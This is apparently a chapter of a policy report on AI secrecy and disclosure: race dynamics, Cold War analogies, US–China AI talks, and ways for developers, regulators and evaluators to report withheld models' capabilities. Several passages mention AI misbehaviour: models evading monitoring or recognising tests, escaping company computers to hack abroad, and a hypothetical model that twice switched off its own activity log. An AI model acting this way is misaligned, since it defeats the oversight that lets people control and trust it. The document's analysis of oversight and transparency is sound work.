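| Distance between developers | They are close but do not know it | They are far apart but do not know it |
| Effect of a small lead | It almost certainly decides the race | Luck or later work can still reverse it |
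| Rivals' guesses | They underestimate the hidden model | They overestimate it |
| What developers prefer | Each would race whatever the others did | Each would hold back if it trusted the others |
| What the developer hides | Methods that would help rivals catch up | Evidence that it is keeping an agreement |

The conditions can conflict. Two developers may be so close that learning each other's scores would make them cut safety, yet also need those scores to reach a slowdown agreement they can trust. Publishing the scores without an agreement could then make the race worse. It would be safest to set up the limits and the evaluators before disclosing the scores, or at the same time.

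In late 2026, the leading companies already assumed that their rivals had stronger unreleased models, so secrecy mainly hid how much stronger those models were. Small leads had not yet made much difference, and several chief executives said they wanted to slow down together. If they meant it, hiding test scores and the pace of progress was more likely to speed up the race than slow it. Hiding training methods probably still slowed rivals down.

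This judgement would change if automated research made small leads decisive. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. A company might then want to conceal how close it was to its rivals. But if it had published its scores regularly until then, its rivals would notice when it stopped.

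## Whether hidden progress steadies or alarms rival states

A company that suspects a rival of hiding a strong model can work faster, cut corners or give up. A state with the same suspicion can also spy on the rival company, threaten that company's government, or sabotage or bomb the data centre. States also tend to plan for the worst case, because a surprise attack does far more harm than an unneeded precaution.

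Suppose a government could fully protect its power grid against a rival's hacking model for $1 billion, and a successful attack would do $50 billion of damage. The protection is worth buying if the chance of such an attack is above 2%. If the rival's denial persuades the government to lower its estimate from 10% to 5%, it will still buy the protection. This reasoning is more dangerous when the precaution is a larger arsenal or an early strike, because those also threaten the rival.

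### Hidden strength and failed bargains

Because war is wasteful, two states that agreed on their chances of winning could usually find a settlement they both preferred to fighting. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that states sometimes fail to find one partly because each has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it.

In an invented example, states A and B dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. A has a sealed model that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 80%. A expects 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting, so it rejects any smaller share. B doesn't know about the model, so it expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting and offers A at most 60. They therefore cannot agree. If B knew about the model, it would expect only 10 from fighting, and both states would prefer any settlement that gave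 A between 70 and 90 to war.

State A cannot solve this by announcing the model, because a state without such a model would make the same claim to get a better deal. A could prove its strength by breaking into state B's computers, but B would then repair the flaws A had used, and the break-in might itself start a war.

Fearon's other explanation is that a state may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose A's model will be ready next year and B knows it. A can promise to settle for half, but next year it will be strong enough to demand at least 70. That would leave B with at most 30, less than the 40 it can expect from fighting now. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to AI and puts more weight on this one. It argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. Disclosure would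 not remove that risk, and could increase it by showing B how quickly its position was getting worse.

Ambiguity can protect a state. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction and refuses inspections. Because a big power cannot be sure that the small one is unarmed, the small one has less need to arm. The blog post *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008) gives Israel, Iraq and Iran as examples of states whose leaders used ambiguity. Most observers believe that Israel has nuclear weapons, though it has never confirmed this. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that ambiguity does not always prevent an attack. Iraq's did not save it from invasion in 2003, and the invaders found no stockpiles.

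Ambiguity about a state's strength can fail to protect it because different enemies fear different things. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* considers a state with one enemy that would attack it for being weak and another that would attack to stop it becoming strong. Suppose the first enemy gains 10 by attacking an unarmed state but loses 40 if the state is armed. It attacks only if it thinks the chance of weapons is below 20%. The second gains 20 by destroying a real weapons programme and loses 10 if there is none, so it attacks if it thinks the chance is above 33%. The state is safe from both only while they put the chance between 20% and 33%.

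States are also less likely to bluff about AI instead of building it. A state that bluffs about missiles saves the cost of building them, but a strong AI model is useful for research and business as well as war, so a state has reasons to build one even if its rivals already believe it has.

States could agree to limit their arsenals and let each other check. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring is the main obstacle, because it has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying but not so much that it endangers the state. The Belfer Center's summary of a seminar by Vaynman, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, explains that the information inspectors collect can also expose targets and other capabilities. An inspector who read a company's training records to check a limit on AI would learn the company's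 methods, and perhaps which buildings to attack. An article in War on the Rocks is more hopeful. It argues that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones, though it too calls for balancing transparency and secrecy.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country by May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down and the flights ended.

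Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. The table shows how American intelligence agencies' estimates changed.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Possibly 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
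| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number in 1961 | About 4 in service, plus a few test launchers |

The highest figure was about 125 times the true one. It was an estimate of what Soviet industry could build, not of what analysts had seen, so it was close to a worst case. The knowledge gap was negative because outsiders thought the Soviet force was stronger than it was.

Satellite photographs did the most to correct the error. In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from its Corona satellites, and that mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. Over the next year, more missions photographed most of the places where analysts expected missile bases and found very few bases. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, also reported that the missile force was small.

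Khrushchev's boasts fit Fearon's account of why states misrepresent their strength. They also partly fit Baliga and Sjöström's theory, because the bluff let him put off building. The first Soviet missile was clumsy and took hours to prepare, and he could wait for a better one while the Americans feared hundreds. But the United States built against the force it feared, eventually deploying 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, said in 1967 that his country would not have needed so large an arsenal with more accurate information about Soviet plans.

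In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defense, said publicly that American nuclear forces were much stronger than the Soviet Union's. The true balance reassured Washington but not Moscow. A year later Khrushchev was placing shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to close the gap quickly.

The case also supports Coe and Vaynman's argument. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. Khrushchev called this spying, and the photographs would have shown the United States where to aim its bombers and how small his arsenal was. Satellites made his consent unnecessary. They let each side count the other's launchers without learning how the missiles worked, and the first agreement to limit these missiles, signed in 1972, limited the number of launchers.

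### Flyorov's letter

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. In April he wrote to Stalin and urged him to start work on a bomb, citing this silence as a sign that others were already working on one.

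He was right about the cause. American physicists had begun to hold back fission papers in 1940, mainly to keep them from Germany. But the inference was weaker than it may look. Suppose 20 physicists each had an even chance of publishing on fission in a given year. If their decisions were independent, the chance that none of them published would be about one in a million. The war, however, gave them all a reason to change subject at once, and many physicists moved to radar. If there was a 10% chance that the war alone would have stopped them all from publishing, the silence was only about ten times as likely with a secret bomb project as without one.

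Flyorov's letter may also have mattered less than it does in the story. Soviet spies had obtained a secret British report on the feasibility of a bomb in 1941, months before he visited the library. The Soviet government restarted uranium research in September 1942. German physicists could have noticed the same missing papers, yet those the British had interned were astonished by the news of Hiroshima in August 1945. The Soviet Union, with its spies and an alert physicist, found out about the bomb project despite the secrecy, but the public learned nothing about it until the bomb was dropped.

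### Where the comparison with AI fails

Corona's photographs could settle the argument about missiles because the early Soviet launch sites were enormous and needed railways. A satellite can find a data centre, but its photographs do not show which models run there. A model's weights are computer files that their owner can copy and keep almost anywhere, so a model, unlike a missile, may survive the bombing of the site that houses it.

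Khrushchev knew how many missiles he had, but a government may not know which AI models its own companies are withholding. It therefore cannot reliably reassure a rival, even if it wants to. Even the companies and their evaluators cannot measure the strongest models precisely.

AI models change faster than missile forces. A photograph of a missile base was still useful months later, but a company's best model can change while evaluators are still measuring it. Unlike the missiles of 1961, models can also help design their successors and act without orders, which could include leaving the company's computers and breaking into another country's.

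These differences mostly make it harder for a rival to correct a mistaken estimate, but they do not show whether the estimate will be too high or too low. The Americans overestimated Soviet missiles after years of Soviet boasting, while the German physicists underestimated an American project they had heard nothing about.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. In their account, no state tries to gain a decisive lead in AI because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project.

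A state trying to stop a rival's AI project would begin with spying and covert interference, such as hacking to spoil a training run. It might then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to physical attacks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states already face roughly this threat, because AI projects are easy to spy on and damage. They recommend that governments make the likely steps of escalation clear to each other and build data centres far from cities.

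The scheme works only if states can see each other's projects well enough to know when to act. This is Jason Ross Arnold's main criticism in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A state may miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Suppose 5% of a rival's large projects are dangerous, and spies raise the alarm over 80% of those but also over 10% of the harmless ones. A state that struck at every alarm would then hit a harmless project about 70% of the time.

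In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also question whether sabotage would stop a project or merely delay it. A state that expects only a short delay may accept the risk and continue.

A defender of the scheme could answer that a government may be deterred if it believes its rival might detect and wreck a project costing tens of billions of dollars, even if the rival's spies are often wrong. This argument is reasonable for a large project that has to run for months in a few known buildings, but less convincing if the decisive step is a new training method, which may leave no sign visible to a satellite.

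Strong security makes the problem worse. The Level 5 enclaves described earlier would keep out thieves, but also the spies and saboteurs on whom this kind of deterrence depends. A rival that could no longer see inside might assume the worst. It might even strike before the enclave was finished because, as in Fearon's argument, waiting would only worsen its chances.

### What a rival may conclude from a sealed model

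The effect of a sealed model on a rival state depends on how much the rival already knows.

If a developer announces a model and publishes its test results, a rival state can work out which of its own systems are in danger and protect them. The rival has less need to guess, but it may still fear the next model. It may also see the model as a national weapon if the developer's government controls who can use it, as the United States did when it briefly restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026.

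If the rival only suspects that the model exists, a denial will not help much, as the power-grid example showed. The rival may spy harder, build faster or both. Its response also depends on how far ahead it believes the other side is. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A rumour of a much stronger sealed model could discourage Chinese efforts or make them more urgent, and US officials could not be sure which.

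A rival that has broken into the developer's network may know more than the developer's own government. Accurate information could calm it, as Corona calmed the Americans. But spies usually see only part of the evidence. A spy who read only Anthropic's staff polls, for example, would probably greatly overestimate how much the company's progress had sped up.

A developer that finds an intruder in its systems cannot easily tell whether it is a spy or a saboteur, because the access needed to read files may also allow someone to delete them. If it misses the intruder, it may rely on a secret lead that its rival already knows about, while only the public remains unaware of the model.

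### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China began to discuss AI as part of their trade negotiations. They held a first dialogue in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries had agreed on an emergency line for AI incidents. The Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞 reports in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* that Bessent wanted a shared understanding of the main risks, including runaway AI agents and non-state hackers.

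Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed the plan at a summit later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions unreleased models. Before the summit, Trump had said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

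On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice for testing advanced models "before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would cover models headed to customers, but not necessarily those their developers never plan to sell. The two countries could also share test methods without disclosing which models they have. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

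Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement covers how armed forces use AI, not how strong their models are, so a state could comply and still hide its best model.

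The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the US and Chinese governments had set their next AI dialogue for 27 November. The article predates the dialogue, so it doesn't include results. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The incident channel may cover unreleased models even though the statements do not name them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents could include accidents during AI research as well as deliberate attacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent that broke into another country's websites would be a likely reason to use the channel. OpenAI's unreleased prototype would have been such a case if Hugging Face had been a Chinese company. But Triolo said both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report incidents. American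 state laws only partly require such reporting.

The Chinese commentator 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, calls for China and the United States to define a major risk and to agree which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. At a forum in Hong Kong in December, several Chinese experts rejected American companies' calls to slow AI down, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. One of them, Gong Ke, still supported compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Reporting may therefore be easier to agree on than a limit on progress.

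Even with a working channel, the two governments might not believe each other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. To prove that an intrusion really was accidental, a government might have to hand over the model's logs, from which the other side could learn what the model could do and how it got in.

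## Reporting capability without releasing the model

A model's full logs can reveal how it works, but outsiders need much less information to judge how capable it is. If a developer announced that its best internal model was about six months ahead of the one it sells, outsiders who believed the announcement could correct most of their error about the internal model's capability. This would shrink the knowledge gap without changing the access gap, because nobody could rebuild the model from the announcement.

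A developer can publish facts about a withheld model's capabilities, send them to a regulator or let an outside evaluator examine them. In each case, its claims are harder to check when it reveals less.

### Notices, scores and delayed reports

The simplest design is a *public notice* that a stronger model exists. Anthropic published something close to this in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company disclosed that its unreleased Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that only its staff would use it.

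Rivals and thieves learn the same fact from a notice as the public does. This adds little security risk for a leading developer, though it may add more for an obscure one. Outsiders cannot check the notice, and a developer could delay it by calling the model unfinished or a research project.

Notices would be more informative if every large developer had to publish one on a fixed date, even when it had nothing stronger than its public model. A developer that wanted to hide a stronger model would then have to lie, and a leak or an employee could later expose the lie.

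Publishing *benchmark scores* or an index value also lets outsiders see how far ahead the model is. This helps rivals and thieves somewhat more than a notice does, but far less than publishing training methods would. However, a single score can mislead. OpenAI measured log-perplexity on its own code because its staff rely most on those figures, but it acknowledges that predicting code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what was in their training data.

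In a more recent example, Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index, about a month of progress, but did much better on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers. Thezvi guesses that the index understated Model 2's ability because Anthropic had not trained the model in a wide range of skills. Readers who saw only the index score would have missed Model 2's research ability, which mattered most for the company's future progress.

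With a *delayed report*, a developer publishes details after a set interval. Rivals gain less from old information, and if the model has gone on sale by then, outsiders can test the earlier claims. But the public is always behind, by about 7 index points for a three-month delay at Anthropic's recent pace. Readers can correct for this if they know the delay and the rate of progress.

A developer could evade this design by extending the delay whenever the news was sensitive, so the rules have to fix the delay in advance and count it from when staff begin using the model, not from its release.

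### Confidential reports and employees

A developer can give a regulator details that are too sensitive to publish, and some laws already partly require this. But officials can check the developer's claims only if they can also see the test data or examine the model. The developer may also control when it has to report. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that under the EU's rules, providers decide which changes to a model are "material" enough to require a new assessment.

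The main security risk is that the regulator becomes another target. A thief would learn much more from a description of the weak points in a company's monitoring than from a list of test scores, which would reveal little. Officials could read the most sensitive pages at the company's offices and keep only their own conclusions.

*Protected disclosure* allows employees to tell an authority about a hidden danger or a false report without losing their jobs. An employee can name the model and the document that contradicts the company's account, so officials know what to ask for. The employees who spoke to Axios in November 2026 gave no measurements of how far ahead the unreleased models were. Through a protected channel, employees could give such figures to officials without revealing them to rivals.

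Officials would have to check these claims too, because an employee may be mistaken or have a grievance. Employees might also reveal more than necessary. The law could limit this risk by protecting employees who tell a named office about a model's existence, capability and dangers, but not those who publish training methods.

A company could evade such a law by letting fewer people know that a report is false. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of disclosing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person discloses it is about 98% if 200 people know, 64% if 50 do and 18% if 10 do. In reality, colleagues share many reasons to stay silent, so having more people who know raises the chance of disclosure by less than this.

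Staff can notice a false report without access to the model's weights, so tight security doesn't have to conflict with disclosure. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. Within that limit, a company could let 20 people handle the weights and still let 200 see the test results.

### Conclusions without evidence

An outside evaluator can examine confidential evidence and publish only its judgement. METR distinguishes openness about conclusions from openness about evidence. When an evaluator can be open about its conclusions, it decides what to say about the risk, and the company cannot change what it says. Openness about evidence also lets readers weigh the data, compare it with other sources and perhaps reach a different conclusion.

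According to a German reprint on uncutnews.ch, METR could publish its overall conclusions about Anthropic in November 2026, but said it had not achieved transparency about the evidence. Thezvi reports that the assessment still led many readers to expect faster progress.

An evaluator can be partly open about its evidence by describing what is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, unless the text notes otherwise, the four participating companies had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* explains that METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose.

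When METR reviewed Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged the redactions by four criteria:

- *Scope* is the general nature and extent of the redactions.
- *Justification* is whether METR agreed with the company's public reasons for them.
- *Balance* is whether they weighed the company's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency.
- *Materiality* is whether the missing information was important.

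These judgements help readers decide how far to trust a report, but readers still have to take the evaluator's word for them. A second evaluator with the same access could check the first one's work.

Confidential evidence is also less secure once an evaluator has a copy. METR's *Updates* page records two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that works on the developer's own machines holds less confidential material for attackers to steal.

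A developer can evade scrutiny by refusing requests or setting narrow questions. It may also ask the evaluator only to review the developer's argument, not to build an independent one.

### Charnock and colleagues' framework

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Jacob Charnock and three colleagues at MATS Research list questions, in four categories, that a developer could answer in either a public or a confidential report.

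| Category | Example questions | Risks they concede | Their remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Are internal models variants of public ones? How do they score on tests relevant to AI research? What share of the computing for internal use do they take? | Rivals may learn of a new training run or speed up their own research; difficult tests are expensive to run | Tell regulators first and the public after a short delay; publish rounded or relative figures; test after major updates or every 90 days |
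| Usage | What work do the models do? How long do they run without human direction? What share of their changes to training systems do experts review? | Rivals may copy new uses; heavy reliance on AI may attract criticism | Publish general descriptions; give details to trusted third parties |
| Safety mitigations | What safeguards exist? How has the company tested them? Do the models recognise tests or evade monitoring? | Attackers, or a misaligned model, may learn how to get around the safeguards | Publish redacted summaries; send details through the secure systems that auditors use |
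| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? Who has access? How does it respond to worrying behaviour? | Bad publicity; staff may avoid looking for problems; companies may point to rivals with weaker rules | Publish summaries; allow confidential reviews |

Charnock and colleagues separate alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch violations. Describing how a company trains a model to be honest seldom helps an attacker, but describing exactly what its monitor looks for might. A company can also state how strong its defences are without explaining how they work. For example, Delaney and Acharya note that Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with RAND's Security Level 2.

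If developers cannot answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions. How do internal models differ in capability from public ones? What safeguards do the internal models have? Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how would it respond? What share of changes to its training systems do human experts review, and how? Charnock and colleagues accept that the last answer may have to stay confidential, because it could reveal gaps in oversight.

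Only the question about capability directly addresses the knowledge gap. Charnock and colleagues mainly want to know whether internal use is safe, which may be why they gave lower priority to the time horizons of the tasks that staff give these models. Someone trying to judge the state of AI would probably rank time horizons higher.

They prefer a standalone report to a section in a system card, because the section might leave out internal work that did not contribute to the released model. The report would come out every 90 days, or sooner if there was a significant change. They suggest a change might count as significant if it undermines the company's *safety case*, its published argument that its use of a model is safe enough. A company whose risks had barely changed could file a short update.

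Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would find these reports hard to verify, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later expose them. That seems too optimistic if nobody checks the record. If a false statement had a 10% chance of discovery and California imposed its maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine would be only $100,000. Damage to the developer's reputation might cost more, but only if someone discovered the falsehood. Charnock and colleagues also call for stronger outside oversight.

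### A worked disclosure

Suppose a developer has a sealed model about six months ahead of its best public one. The public model scores 160 on a capability index and the sealed one scores 170. The developer might publish this notice:

> We have a model that is more capable than any we sell. It scores about 170 on the index, compared with 160 for our best public model. At our recent pace, that gap is about six months of progress. Our staff use it for programming and AI research, and we have no release date. It is much better than our public models at finding and exploiting software flaws, so operators of important systems should install overdue updates now. We will update this notice within 90 days.

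The developer leaves out the model's size, training methods, location and exact test results, along with any misbehaviour. Readers also have no proof that the score is right.

Its report to the regulator could be more specific:

> The model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 31 of 50 attempts, compared with 3 of 50 for our public model. It works for up to 12 hours without human direction. Experts review 40% of its changes to our training systems, and another model screens the rest. During testing, it twice switched off its own activity log, so we moved the log to a system it cannot access. Twenty people have access to the model's weights.

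Officials learn how staff use the model and what has gone wrong, but do not receive the weights, the training methods or the records behind these figures. The public sees none of this report, so it does not learn that the model switched off its log.

An evaluator that had examined the model at the developer's offices might publish this brief:

> We tested the model for three weeks with its refusals removed. We estimated that its index score was between 168 and 174. With more computing power than the developer had used, it completed the simulated attack in 38 of 50 attempts. We agree that the immediate risk from internal use is low, but this judgment depends on evidence about monitoring that we are not allowed to publish. The developer refused our request for records of failed training runs. We saw no evidence of a stronger model, but could not rule one out.

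The brief omits the evidence that persuaded the evaluator, including how the monitoring works. The evaluator also cannot describe anything the company kept from it.

Before the notice, outsiders who assumed the best public model was the best in existence underestimated the developer by 10 points. If they believed only half of the claimed lead, their error would fall to 5 points. If they then accepted the middle of the evaluator's range, their estimate would be 171, which is 1 point too high. The access gap would still be 10 points. Thieves would learn that the model was good at hacking, which might make them try harder to steal it, but they would learn nothing about how to reach it.

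### Objections to reporting

Developers can understate a model's gains by choosing which scores to publish. Suppose a new model gains 10 points on average across 20 tests, and the gains vary with a standard deviation of 8. If the developer published only the five smallest gains, they would average close to zero. Agreeing on the tests beforehand prevents this, but the developer could still run them with too little computing power or describe the results in reassuring words. METR saw both the private and public versions of Anthropic's August report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. An evaluator with that kind of access is the best defence against both underpowered tests and reassuring wording.

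News of a large lead may also spur rivals. Evaluators could reduce this danger by combining assessments of individual developers into public reports on the industry, as METR (2025) planned to do. The public would learn roughly how strong the best models were, but not who had them. A company that knew its own score could still tell whether it was behind, so a leading developer might publish only a range and give the exact figure to the regulator.

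Reporting would cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If it cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million, but 10% for one with $20 million. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the cost, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company lists its internal models. Delaney and Acharya want requirements to increase with a model's capability and to be minimal for basic models. This seems fairer than a threshold based only on revenue, because a small company could build a dangerous model.

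An evaluator may be lenient with a developer whose cooperation it needs. METR depends on developers for access but not for income, and its *Updates* page reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026. METR lists 22 risk assessments and marks 19 as partnerships with companies. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Evaluators need permission to test a withheld model, but not to test downloadable models like these.

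An evaluator's approval is informative only if the evaluator might have rejected the model. Suppose readers think there is a 50% chance that a model is safe. If the evaluator approves 95% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, its approval should raise their estimate to 76%. If it becomes so lenient that it approves 90% of unsafe models, its approval should raise their estimate to only 51%.

METR's public criticism of Anthropic's evidence suggests that METR has not become too lenient, but it would be safer not to rely on one organisation's character. A regulator could choose the evaluator, replace it every few years and require developers to give it access. The evaluator could then publish criticism without risking that access.

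Developers could also let vetted researchers use the withheld model directly. These researchers could study behaviour that nobody had thought to include in a report, but each account would give thieves another way to break in or to copy the model's outputs.
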